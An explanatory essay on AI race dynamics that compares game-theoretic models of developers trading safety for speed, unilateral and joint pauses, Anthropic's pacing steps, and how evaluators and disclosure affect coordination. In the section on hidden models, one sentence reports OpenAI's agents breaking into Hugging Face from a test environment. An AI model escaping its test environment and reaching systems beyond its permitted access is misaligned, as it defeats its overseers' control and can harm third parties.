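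Some officials reject the argument that fewer developers would be safer. The European Union's antitrust chief says competition in AI reduces risk, according to the legal news service Law360 (*EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Competition could do this through what *Should there be just one western AGI project* calls "races to the top" on safety, where developers try to be safer than one another. That seems most likely for faults that customers notice, such as a model that leaks their data. Customers have less reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

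The same essay weighs merging all Western projects into one. A merger would end the race among them and might make their secrets easier to protect. It would also concentrate power, and its effect on the race with China is unclear. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, which implies that three equal companies could progress about 1.7 times as fast if they pooled their compute. The merged project could choose to go slower if it had no rival, but might well use the extra speed if it feared a Chinese one.

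Critics of the proposed slowdown suspect that the largest companies want protection from competitors. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports the concern that a slowdown would entrench the leading companies just as many others are trying to catch up. Those companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so they can slow down together. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Trump administration said the companies were building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

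In Bueno de Mesquita's less cynical explanation, companies may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But in the paper's model, a company that sincerely fears disaster also has a reason to want fewer competitors, since each new one makes the race more dangerous. A company's wish to keep others out is therefore poor evidence of whether it is acting from self-interest or from fear of disaster.

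The number of developers may fall even if no government wants it to. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a financial crash could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that regulators in the United States and Europe are already investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI industry. A crash might eventually leave fewer companies in a slower race, but before then, companies close to failure would have little to lose and so more reason to gamble.

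Even on Gan's figures, mergers are a poor substitute for a common speed limit. Going from three developers to two lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 53%, while a common speed limit lowers it to 6% with all three still in business. A single developer would choose the same pace as that limit, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all of the industry's losses. But a monopoly also poses the greatest danger of high prices and political power. A common speed limit avoids monopoly, though critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

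## What happens when one company slows down alone?

A company that wants a slower race can slow down without waiting for a law or an agreement. How much this improves safety depends on how its rivals respond. They may slow down too because the company is less of a threat, or speed up because they now have a better chance of winning.

### How rivals respond

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too. In a simplified example with two equal firms, each spends 20% of its resources on speed in equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If one firm publicly commits to 10%, its rival's best response is to drop to about 15%. The rival slows down because it is now the likely winner, so extra speed adds less to its odds of winning, and any disaster would probably come from its own AGI. The chance of disaster falls to about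 13%, compared with 10% if both firms had committed to 10%.

The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22, and its rival's rises to 38. If the rival stayed at 20%, the committed firm would get only 13. Restraint therefore benefits the committed firm only if the rival sees and believes the commitment, and even then the rival gains far more.

In Gan's model, when one developer slows down a little, its rivals may become more careful or may hurry. Each rival's chance of winning the prize goes up, so it has more to lose in a disaster and more reason to be careful. But a month's head start may also become more valuable to it, because a head start adds most to a developer's chance of winning when that chance is near one half. Two evenly matched developers each already have a chance of one half, so a small slowdown by one gives the other only a reason for caution. Developers in a larger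 field start below one half, so they also have some reason to hurry.

For small changes from a level race, rivals slow down only if

Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2),

where Π is the prize, *B* is the value of the business that each developer keeps whoever wins, and *N* is the number of developers. In Gan's main case the prize is worth three businesses.

| Developers | *N*(*N* − 2) | Rivals slow down if the prize is worth | Response when the prize is worth three businesses |
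|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | anything at all | They slow down |
| Three | 3 | more than three businesses | They don't react |
| Four | 8 | more than eight businesses | They want to speed up |

Four developers would already be at the model's maximum of 95% research, so in practice they would just stay there.

Larger steps have a different effect. Gan fixes one of three developers' research share at a low level and calculates how the other two respond. Without any restraint, all three have a research share of 50%, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

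| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Disaster probability if one developer is restrained | Disaster probability if all three are | Share of the common rule's benefit that one achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one of three developers slows down unilaterally, it achieves less than a third of the benefit of all three doing so, even though its rivals also slow down somewhat. The other two are still racing, and they are dangerous enough to make a disaster likely even without the third.

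In the model, a developer that cuts its research to 0.06% has only about a 1% chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. If it cuts to 10% instead, it arrives about ten months after its rivals, but the lower risk of disaster offsets nearly all of the loss from arriving late, and its expected payoff falls by only 1% or 2%. In this model, a company that gave even a little weight to other people's losses would cut its research to 10% on its own.

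### Stopping for good or stopping on trial

In November 2026, writers on AI safety argued over a more drastic form of restraint, SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends it by arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell others to stop too. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes a strategy built on that demand. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as preferring first a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and then a pause among the companies that care most about alignment.

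Alexander also wants to keep a "plan C" open in case neither happens. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes a plan in which the more careful companies would build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could. They would then use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before a careless rival caught up.

A reader's comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates this reasoning with numbers. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if any competitor does. The commenter concludes that stopping alone is a bad bet, but that depends on how likely the others are to follow. If a joint pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, stopping alone is worthwhile when it has at least a 57% chance of getting the others to stop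 too.

The calculation also assumes that the company is right to think itself safer than its rivals. Every developer can believe this, but they can't all be correct. If the chance of a good outcome is really 60% no matter who builds the AI, a company that stops doesn't make a good outcome less likely. Vitalik has a similar complaint about plan C. He considers it functionally the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore go faster.

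In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its capability research on terms it sets itself. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if nobody else pauses.

The option to resume cutting safety makes a large difference in the assurance game. Suppose two developers are both cutting safety and earning 2 each per round. If one is careful for a single round while the rival keeps cutting, it earns 1 less that round. If the rival then joins it in being careful, each earns 4 per round from then on. With ten rounds left, the developer would risk 1 to gain 20, so the trial is worthwhile if the rival has more than a 5% chance of following. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival that thinks only about the next round would not follow.

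A company could instead promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that such a promise is any easier to get than an actual pause. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors were doing or would do, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

### From safety policies to calls for a slowdown

Some companies planned for careless rivals in their safety policies well before 2026. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause at the time. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, it would add little to the risk itself.

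Such a clause can discourage a rival from cutting safety first, because any advantage would end once the company responded. But it also makes the company's restraint less credible, since everyone knows it may not last. The company might also invoke the clause by mistake if it misjudged what a rival had done.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In June, according to The Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, and promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need. But Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a pause by a single developer would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation that was needed.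 Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

In Gan's model, a developer that almost stops loses nearly all chance of winning the prize, and the chance of disaster is still 57%. This result is close to Anthropic's argument. But a pause that achieves 27% of the benefit of a common rule does more than change who leads. Anthropic's argument also leaves out the milder slowdown, from which a developer in the model loses very little.

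OpenAI gave a different reason for not acting alone. According to The Inquirer, OpenAI said in a report published the day before Anthropic's post that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. The employees who signed July's petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, also wanted an international framework.

In a September essay, Amodei took up the petition's phrase and proposed three steps. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the outside evaluators. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard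 models, not halting training.

Other executives, including Altman and Musk, responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented.

### What Anthropic does alone

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law and described steps Anthropic had already taken. Parekh reports that Amodei presented the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Comparing the steps with the proposed law shows how much still depends on other companies.

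| Subject | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | It has begun working with evaluators inside the company | Every frontier developer gives evaluators employee-like access |
| Using a new model to improve the next one | It waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier | Every frontier developer waits perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency can extend the wait |
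| Training new models | It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks | The government blocks training above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety |
| Releasing new models | It paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Mandatory tests, with power to block a release |

According to Parekh, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company can still use a new model for safety and security research during the 14-day wait.

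The six-week delay was mainly meant to let Anthropic protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31%. The loss would be larger if real customers cared more about having the newest model than Gan assumes.

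Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. If people lose control of AI after six more generations of models, and no progress happens during the waits, the waits would delay that point by a total of 84 days. Häggström says there may be fewer than six generations left.

By the same calculation, a 60-day wait causes a 360-day delay. As a rough comparison, an 84-day delay by one developer in Gan's model lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to about 73%, while the best common rule that delays all three developers by up to a year lowers it to 47%. Both figures for the delay are probably too high, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waiting periods. But most of the difference in risk comes from how long the delay is and how many companies accept it, and Anthropic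 offers the longer wait only as part of a law.

Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". In the essay, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

### Leading by example

Amodei expects Anthropic's conduct to influence its rivals in a way the models leave out. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure.

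Other companies may have followed Anthropic in committing to outside evaluators. Less than three weeks after Anthropic's commitment, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that included independent auditors or evaluators. The government's involvement makes it hard to tell how much Anthropic's example contributed. Evaluators also slow a company down only a little, so their spread is weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay.

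Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence over the others, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into both races. If even the best current practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, that is a poor trade. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

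Development did not visibly slow after the September essay. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). METR's researchers thought much of the speedup came from AI helping with the work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November Epoch AI had rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The next day, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks.

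These releases show that the September statements alone did not stop companies from releasing new models. They don't prove that the executives were insincere, since the companies had probably done much of the work on the models before September and nobody had yet agreed on a joint slowdown. A better test of Anthropic's later steps will be whether it keeps to them if a rival pulls ahead.

### Fear or self-interest?

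In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects the comparison between METR's evaluators and bank supervisors, because the supervisors are backed by serious government penalties.

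In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Amodei defends the company by saying that it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it does not.

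The share sale went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, according to ABC News. The sale is weak evidence of the company's motives. A company that wanted only profit and one that sincerely believed it had to stay at the frontier to make AI safer would both have gone ahead, since both need money for compute. A company's refusal to stop unless others do is equally weak evidence, because in the assurance game even a developer that fears disaster cuts safety if it expects its rival to.

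A delay that a company accepts regardless of what its rivals do is better evidence, if the delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished the initial training of some models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. The evaluators inside Anthropic could help establish whether the delay was real if they saw the original schedule and could publish what they found.

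Even a real delay reveals little about how much a company fears disaster if the company loses little by delaying. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its steps. Other news may have moved the price, but there was no sign that investors expected the delay to do serious damage. In Gan's model, a developer that cares only about its own profits loses almost nothing by going moderately slower than its rivals, so small steps don't show whether a developer cares only about profits or about everyone. If Anthropic alone adopted a 60-day wait, that would be much stronger evidence of concern. The support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis in September is weaker evidence than Anthropic's delay, because a company loses nothing by endorsing a joint slowdown until someone writes the rule.

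## Can rivals slow down together without a regulator?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined, and replied "I think so". Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why coordination is hard when each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did.

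Companies can sometimes slow down together without an enforceable agreement. If each can see what the other is doing and respond, the prospect of a renewed race may deter both from speeding up. Gan's developers can't respond to each other because they choose one research share and keep it. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond in two models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows firms to speed up and slow down whenever they like, while *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never start again.

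### A safety threshold that keeps rising

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed between zero and one. A firm that runs at full speed for a year adds one unit to its capability. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one.

There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. Because the hazard comes from having the capability, it continues during a pause until the threshold rises to that firm's level.

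A firm's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at a rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A *racing* firm always goes at full speed. A *pacing* firm adjusts to its position:

- If the firms are level and below the threshold, both go at full speed until they reach it, and then rise with it at speed *g*.
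- If they are level and a little above the threshold, both pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, both race.
- If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed. The leader does whatever pays best in response, which may mean slowing down and letting its rival catch up.

A strategy is an equilibrium here only if neither firm would want to change it from any starting position, including those where one firm is ahead. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)*α*, and pacing is an equilibrium when it is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

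### Three pairs of firms

Suppose the threshold rises at half of full speed, *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10% and firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. The cut-offs are 0.5 × (20% − 10%) = 5% and 0.5 × 20% = 10%.

A stream of profits is worth the current yearly profit divided by (discount rate + hazard − growth rate). With a hazard of 3%, racing is worth 1/(15% + 3% − 10%), or 12.5 times a firm's current yearly profit. The table gives the same calculation for three pairs of firms that start at the threshold. Its fourth column is for the case where the leader paces, its rival races, and the lead is too large for the rival ever to catch up.

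| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Only the leader paces | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

At 3%, each firm can get at least 12.5 by racing, whatever its rival does. A promise to pace for 10 would not last.

At 7%, both firms prefer pacing. A firm that broke away would start a race worth only 8.3, and the threat of that race deters both from doing so. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too, because when the firms are level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger. The rival's capability is enough to cause a disaster. Both outcomes are stable, as in the assurance game, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

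With a 12% hazard, the racing strategy fails because a leader would abandon it. A leader at the threshold is the only possible source of danger until its rival catches up, so it can temporarily remove the danger by slowing down. Slowing down is worth more to the leader (6.7) than racing would be even if its lead lasted forever (5.9). With a 7% hazard, a leader slows down only if its lead is smaller than about 2.3 years of full-speed progress, because a larger lead is too valuable to give up.

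A firm that fears a race can therefore sometimes protect itself by falling behind, because its rival, alone in front, then has more reason to be careful. Under some further conditions, Fudenberg and Koh use this to set an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date that holds in every equilibrium.

Even where pacing is the only one of the two strategies to survive, it doesn't guarantee safety. If level firms are already above the threshold, they are exposed to the hazard while they wait for it to catch up. By the paper's formulas, firms facing a 7% hazard will wait up to about 20 months, and firms facing a 12% hazard will wait up to almost four years. If the threshold needs longer than that, they race for ever. Firms that could have sustained a slowdown without a regulator may therefore refuse to begin one if safety has fallen too far behind.

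### What makes pacing easier

Faster progress on safety helps because a pacing firm then gives up less growth. If the threshold rises at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cut-offs fall to 2.5% and 5%. The firms with a 3% hazard can now pace, and racing is no longer an equilibrium for those with a 7% hazard. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

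A higher hazard also favours pacing. Greater patience favours it only if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, because in that case the worst danger lies in the future.

With stronger rivalry, more pairs of firms could pace. If *β* rises from 10% to 15%, the lower cut-off falls from 5% to 2.5%, because a joint race now brings each firm less growth. The upper cut-off stays at 10%, so the racing equilibrium is as hard to remove as before. In Gan's model, by contrast, a stronger contest makes developers go faster. The results differ because Gan's developers can't punish a rival for speeding up.

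Firms that cooperate won't necessarily choose the safe path. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns pushing ahead into danger than by pacing. Each firm tolerates the other's turn because its own will come later. This can happen when *α* is larger than the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. In the example, the firms with a 7% hazard would meet this condition if they discounted at 12% instead of 15%. A regulator therefore can't assume that an arrangement is safe just because the companies keep to it.

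### Hidden models

The threat of a race deters firms from speeding up only if their rivals would notice. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not learn of the progress until months later. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which a firm can race in secret. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close, since neither can go faster than full speed.

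In the example, the longest lag at which pacing survives depends heavily on the hazard:

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.25% | About 6 months |
| 5.5% | About 1 year |
| 6% | About 2 years |
| 7% | About 4.7 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing survives any lag |

A six-month lag therefore only raises the lowest hazard at which firms can pace from 5% to 5.25%. The lag does more harm when competition is fiercer. If *α* is 100%, *β* is 80% and the discount rate is 25%, it raises this minimum from 10% to about 13%.

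The model probably understates the danger of secrecy, because it assumes that a hidden system brings in no profit and poses no risk until the firm deploys it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. If internal models can cause a disaster, a secret race is dangerous even before rivals find out about it.

### Why firms that see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* instead models two firms that develop a technology at full speed until each chooses to stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh argue that stopping could be permanent because a company might find it too costly to rebuild the teams and infrastructure it would need to restart. Only further development creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from the technology it already has, but it earns less if its rival continues.

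Suppose again that *α* is 20% and *β* is 10%. The hazard starts at 5% a year and doubles with every year of development, reaching 20% after two years. Consider first a firm whose rival has already stopped. If it continues, its profits grow at 20% a year, but it risks losing all of them. Continuing is worthwhile while the hazard is below 20%, so the firm stops after two years.

Suppose both firms are still running at that point. If one stops, the other sees this and, as the last firm running, wants to stop immediately. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. It does so because going further would leave it worse off even if its rival did not advance. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, because each one can count on the remaining firms to stop in turn.

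The firms still go further than they would like. If they could choose together when to stop, they would stop after one year, when the hazard reaches 10%, because joint progress raises each firm's profits by only 10% a year. If one firm stopped alone at that point, its rival would continue for another year. By the model's formula, that extra year raises the total chance of disaster from 7% to about 19%.

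In this example, a monopolist would also stop at the two-year point. More generally, the race ends somewhere between a lower limit, where a monopolist would stop, and an upper limit, where a firm would stop if it thought its rival's technology would stay at its current level.

### When news of a stop arrives late

The backward argument depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If firms notice a stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival, still unaware, keeps advancing and the danger continues.

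Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard of 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Their other numbers, read as yearly rates, are an *α* of 50%, a *β* of 25% and a discount rate of 10%. If both firms stop now, each gets 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, each gets about 1.2 times. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets about 0.7 times.

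When the lag is long enough, a firm expects so little from stopping first that it prefers to race. Each firm then races because the other does, and disaster is certain to arrive eventually. With a discount rate *r* and a constant hazard *λ*, this can happen if the average lag is longer than

(*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*).

That is 15 years with these numbers, and it would still be 18 months if firms discounted their profits at 100% a year. Even in such cases, endless racing is only one possible outcome, because there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. A delay of a few months is therefore a poor explanation for an endless race between companies that trust each other to respond.

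Even a shorter lag can make the race go on for too long. Each firm wants to stop second, because it gains ground while its rival stands still, so both may hold out, hoping the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once monitoring is fast enough, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

### Trust between rivals

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever it saw. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type", and in the first version of their paper, "trust" means a firm's belief that its rival is not a crazy type. Two firms that might be willing to stop can stop together at a time both expect, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it finds out.

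With the numbers above and an average lag of two years, there are three zones of trust:

- **Below about 9%**, neither way of stopping works. Every equilibrium is an endless race.
- **Between about 9% and 17%**, the firms can stop together, but neither is willing to go first. Stopping and endless racing are both equilibria.
- **Above about 17%**, it pays to stop first if the rival seems too likely to hold out. At 50% trust, the chance that two firms willing to stop will nevertheless race for ever is at most about 4%.

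Firms need so little trust here because the hazard is extreme. Stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of success justifies the attempt. With a milder hazard, firms need much more trust.

Faster detection can make things worse before it helps. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is willing to stop. A firm that stops when its rival never does loses about 0.44 years of profit compared with racing. The firm thinks this is 90% likely, so its expected loss from this is 0.39 years. It will stop at an agreed time only if waiting for confirmation would cost it more than that, and without an agreed time it will stop first only if it expects to gain more than that from a rival that follows.

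| Average lag | Expected cost of waiting for confirmation | Expected gain from a rival that follows | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.45 | 0.21 | Stopping together |
| 1 year | 0.31 | 0.35 | Neither |
| 3 months | 0.11 | 0.65 | Stopping first |

A firm that waits to confirm that its rival has stopped keeps developing in the meantime, and so keeps risking a disaster. If confirmation takes two years, that risk is large enough to make each firm stop on time. If it takes one year, the risk is smaller, so each firm prefers to let the other stop first, and the plan to stop together collapses. But a one-year lag is still too long for either firm to gain by stopping alone. Going first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about 10 months, because the rival can then respond quickly.

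This reversal occurs only within a limited range of trust, which by the paper's formulas is about 7% to 12% in this illustration. With the growth and discount rates from the first example and a constant hazard of 25%, the range is about 55% to 69%, and detection does harm only if it lags by an average of roughly two years or more. The result is a weak argument against monitoring, though it is a reason to make monitoring fast.

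### How far the assumptions matter

The models in both papers have two firms. With more firms, pacing probably becomes harder, because any one of them can restart the race. Trust also becomes harder to sustain, since the danger persists if even one rival never stops.

The firms also know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that one firm in the first example estimates the hazard at 3% and the other at 12%. The first races because it expects 12.5 from racing and 10 from pacing. The second can't make itself safer by slowing down, since its rival's progress alone sustains the danger, so it races too, to protect its profits. One firm's low estimate is therefore enough to make both race, however high the other's estimate is.

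Executives' own estimates of the danger could fall on either side of the cut-off for pacing, depending on how many years of racing the risk is spread over. A 10% chance of disaster spread over ten years is a hazard of about 1% a year, far inside the example's racing-only region. Spread over two years, it is 5.3% a year, just high enough for pacing. Nobody has measured the growth rates that set the cut-offs for real companies, so the example can't show which region they are in.

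A disaster in these models ruins both companies. That assumption fits a loss of control that destroys the whole industry, but not every danger that worries governments. Terrorists might use an AI model to make a biological weapon that kills many people and leaves both companies in business. Companies that cared only about profit would give that danger almost no weight and race. If a disaster would ruin only the company that caused it, for example through lawsuits, a company could protect itself by slowing down whatever its rival did, so it would have less need to coordinate.

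The first paper also assumes that safety improves at a fixed rate, whatever the firms do. Real companies do much of the safety research themselves, and each may be tempted to rely on what its rival publishes. If that reliance slowed the threshold from a half to a quarter of full speed, the cut-offs would rise to 7.5% and 15%, and the firms with a 7% hazard could no longer pace. A slowdown would also achieve less if safety researchers needed the newest models.

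*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger ends when development stops. In its first version, Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens without each assumption. If firms can restart, the backward argument no longer limits the race. Threats to resume could prolong the race or persuade both firms to stop earlier. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a reversible stop, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes it better.

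If danger remains after everyone has stopped, a firm stops only when its *α* is no larger than the yearly increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. With a discount rate of 15% and a hazard of 5% that is rising by 4 percentage points a year, this threshold is 4/20, or 20%. A firm whose *α* is 20% just meets it and stops. If the hazard is already 25% and rising equally fast, the threshold falls to 4/40, or 10%, and the same firm continues, because it has so little future left to protect that extra danger hardly matters to it. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It gives regulators another reason to act before the danger is severe.

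### What disclosure can do for a regulator

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as METR, working within companies could shorten the monitoring lag by revealing progress on models before their release. This would partly replace a speed limit, because a company would gain less from a burst of speed if it knew its rivals would soon notice. The evaluators would need to report a company's pace quickly, but not its methods. A report that only the company sees, or that appears a year later, would not reassure a rival.

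The effect of disclosure depends on the hazard that companies perceive. In the first example, disclosure achieves nothing when the perceived hazard is 3%, because both firms would race even if they could watch each other constantly. In that case, to protect the public, a regulator would have to limit their speed or make racing less profitable. At 7%, disclosure can help sustain a slowdown but can't start one, because if each firm expects the other to race, seeing it race only confirms the expectation.

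A temporary speed limit might be enough to start a joint slowdown. With a 7% hazard, firms could keep to the slower pace after the limit ended, as long as each expected the other to do so and could check that it did, but with a 3% hazard they would start racing as soon as the limit ended.

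## Does knowing a rival's progress make the race safer?

Evaluators who can confirm that a company has slowed down can usually also see how capable its models are. If they share this information, rivals learn who is ahead and by how much. A developer that learns it has a long lead has time for more testing, but one that learns its rival is a week behind may skip tests to stay ahead.

### Three levels of knowledge

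Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which teams give up safety for speed, and compare the results when teams know more or less about one another. The table applies their formulas to two teams. Enmity is how much a team minds losing. A higher maximum capability *µ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting safety.

| *µ* | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Disaster risk if each team knows only its own | Disaster risk if both know both |
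|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

With *µ* and enmity both at 1, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety, because it probably would not have won anyway. If its capability is 0.5, it lowers its safety to 0.25. The strongest possible team stays at 0.5. It has a reason to be more careful because it is almost sure to win, but the weaker teams' safety cuts have brought them closer behind it.

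When both capabilities are known, the leader picks the highest safety level at which its rival won't try to overtake. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival must drop to 0.3 to catch up, and winning at that level is worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because the leader's AI has a 60% chance of working and the rival values that success half as much as its own. With an enmity of 1, the rival gets nothing from losing, so the leader must lower its safety level to 0.3 to keep the rival from trying to overtake.

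Shared knowledge is therefore most dangerous when the teams are close together, while private knowledge is most dangerous when both are weak. Once *µ* is large, doubling it roughly halves the chance that the teams are close but cuts the chance that both are weak to roughly a quarter. This is why, at an enmity of 0.5, sharing knowledge lowers the risk when *µ* is 1 but raises it when *µ* is 2.

Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance is always the safest case, a result they call "the curse of too much information". In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now learn about their own progress by constantly testing their models, so a regulator can influence only what they know about their rivals.

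### When luck decides part of the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins. Two states build a dangerous military technology and face the same choice between safety and performance, where performance is capability minus safety. A state's odds of winning are e^(*m* × its lead in performance), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 5 and an 88% chance if *m* is 20.

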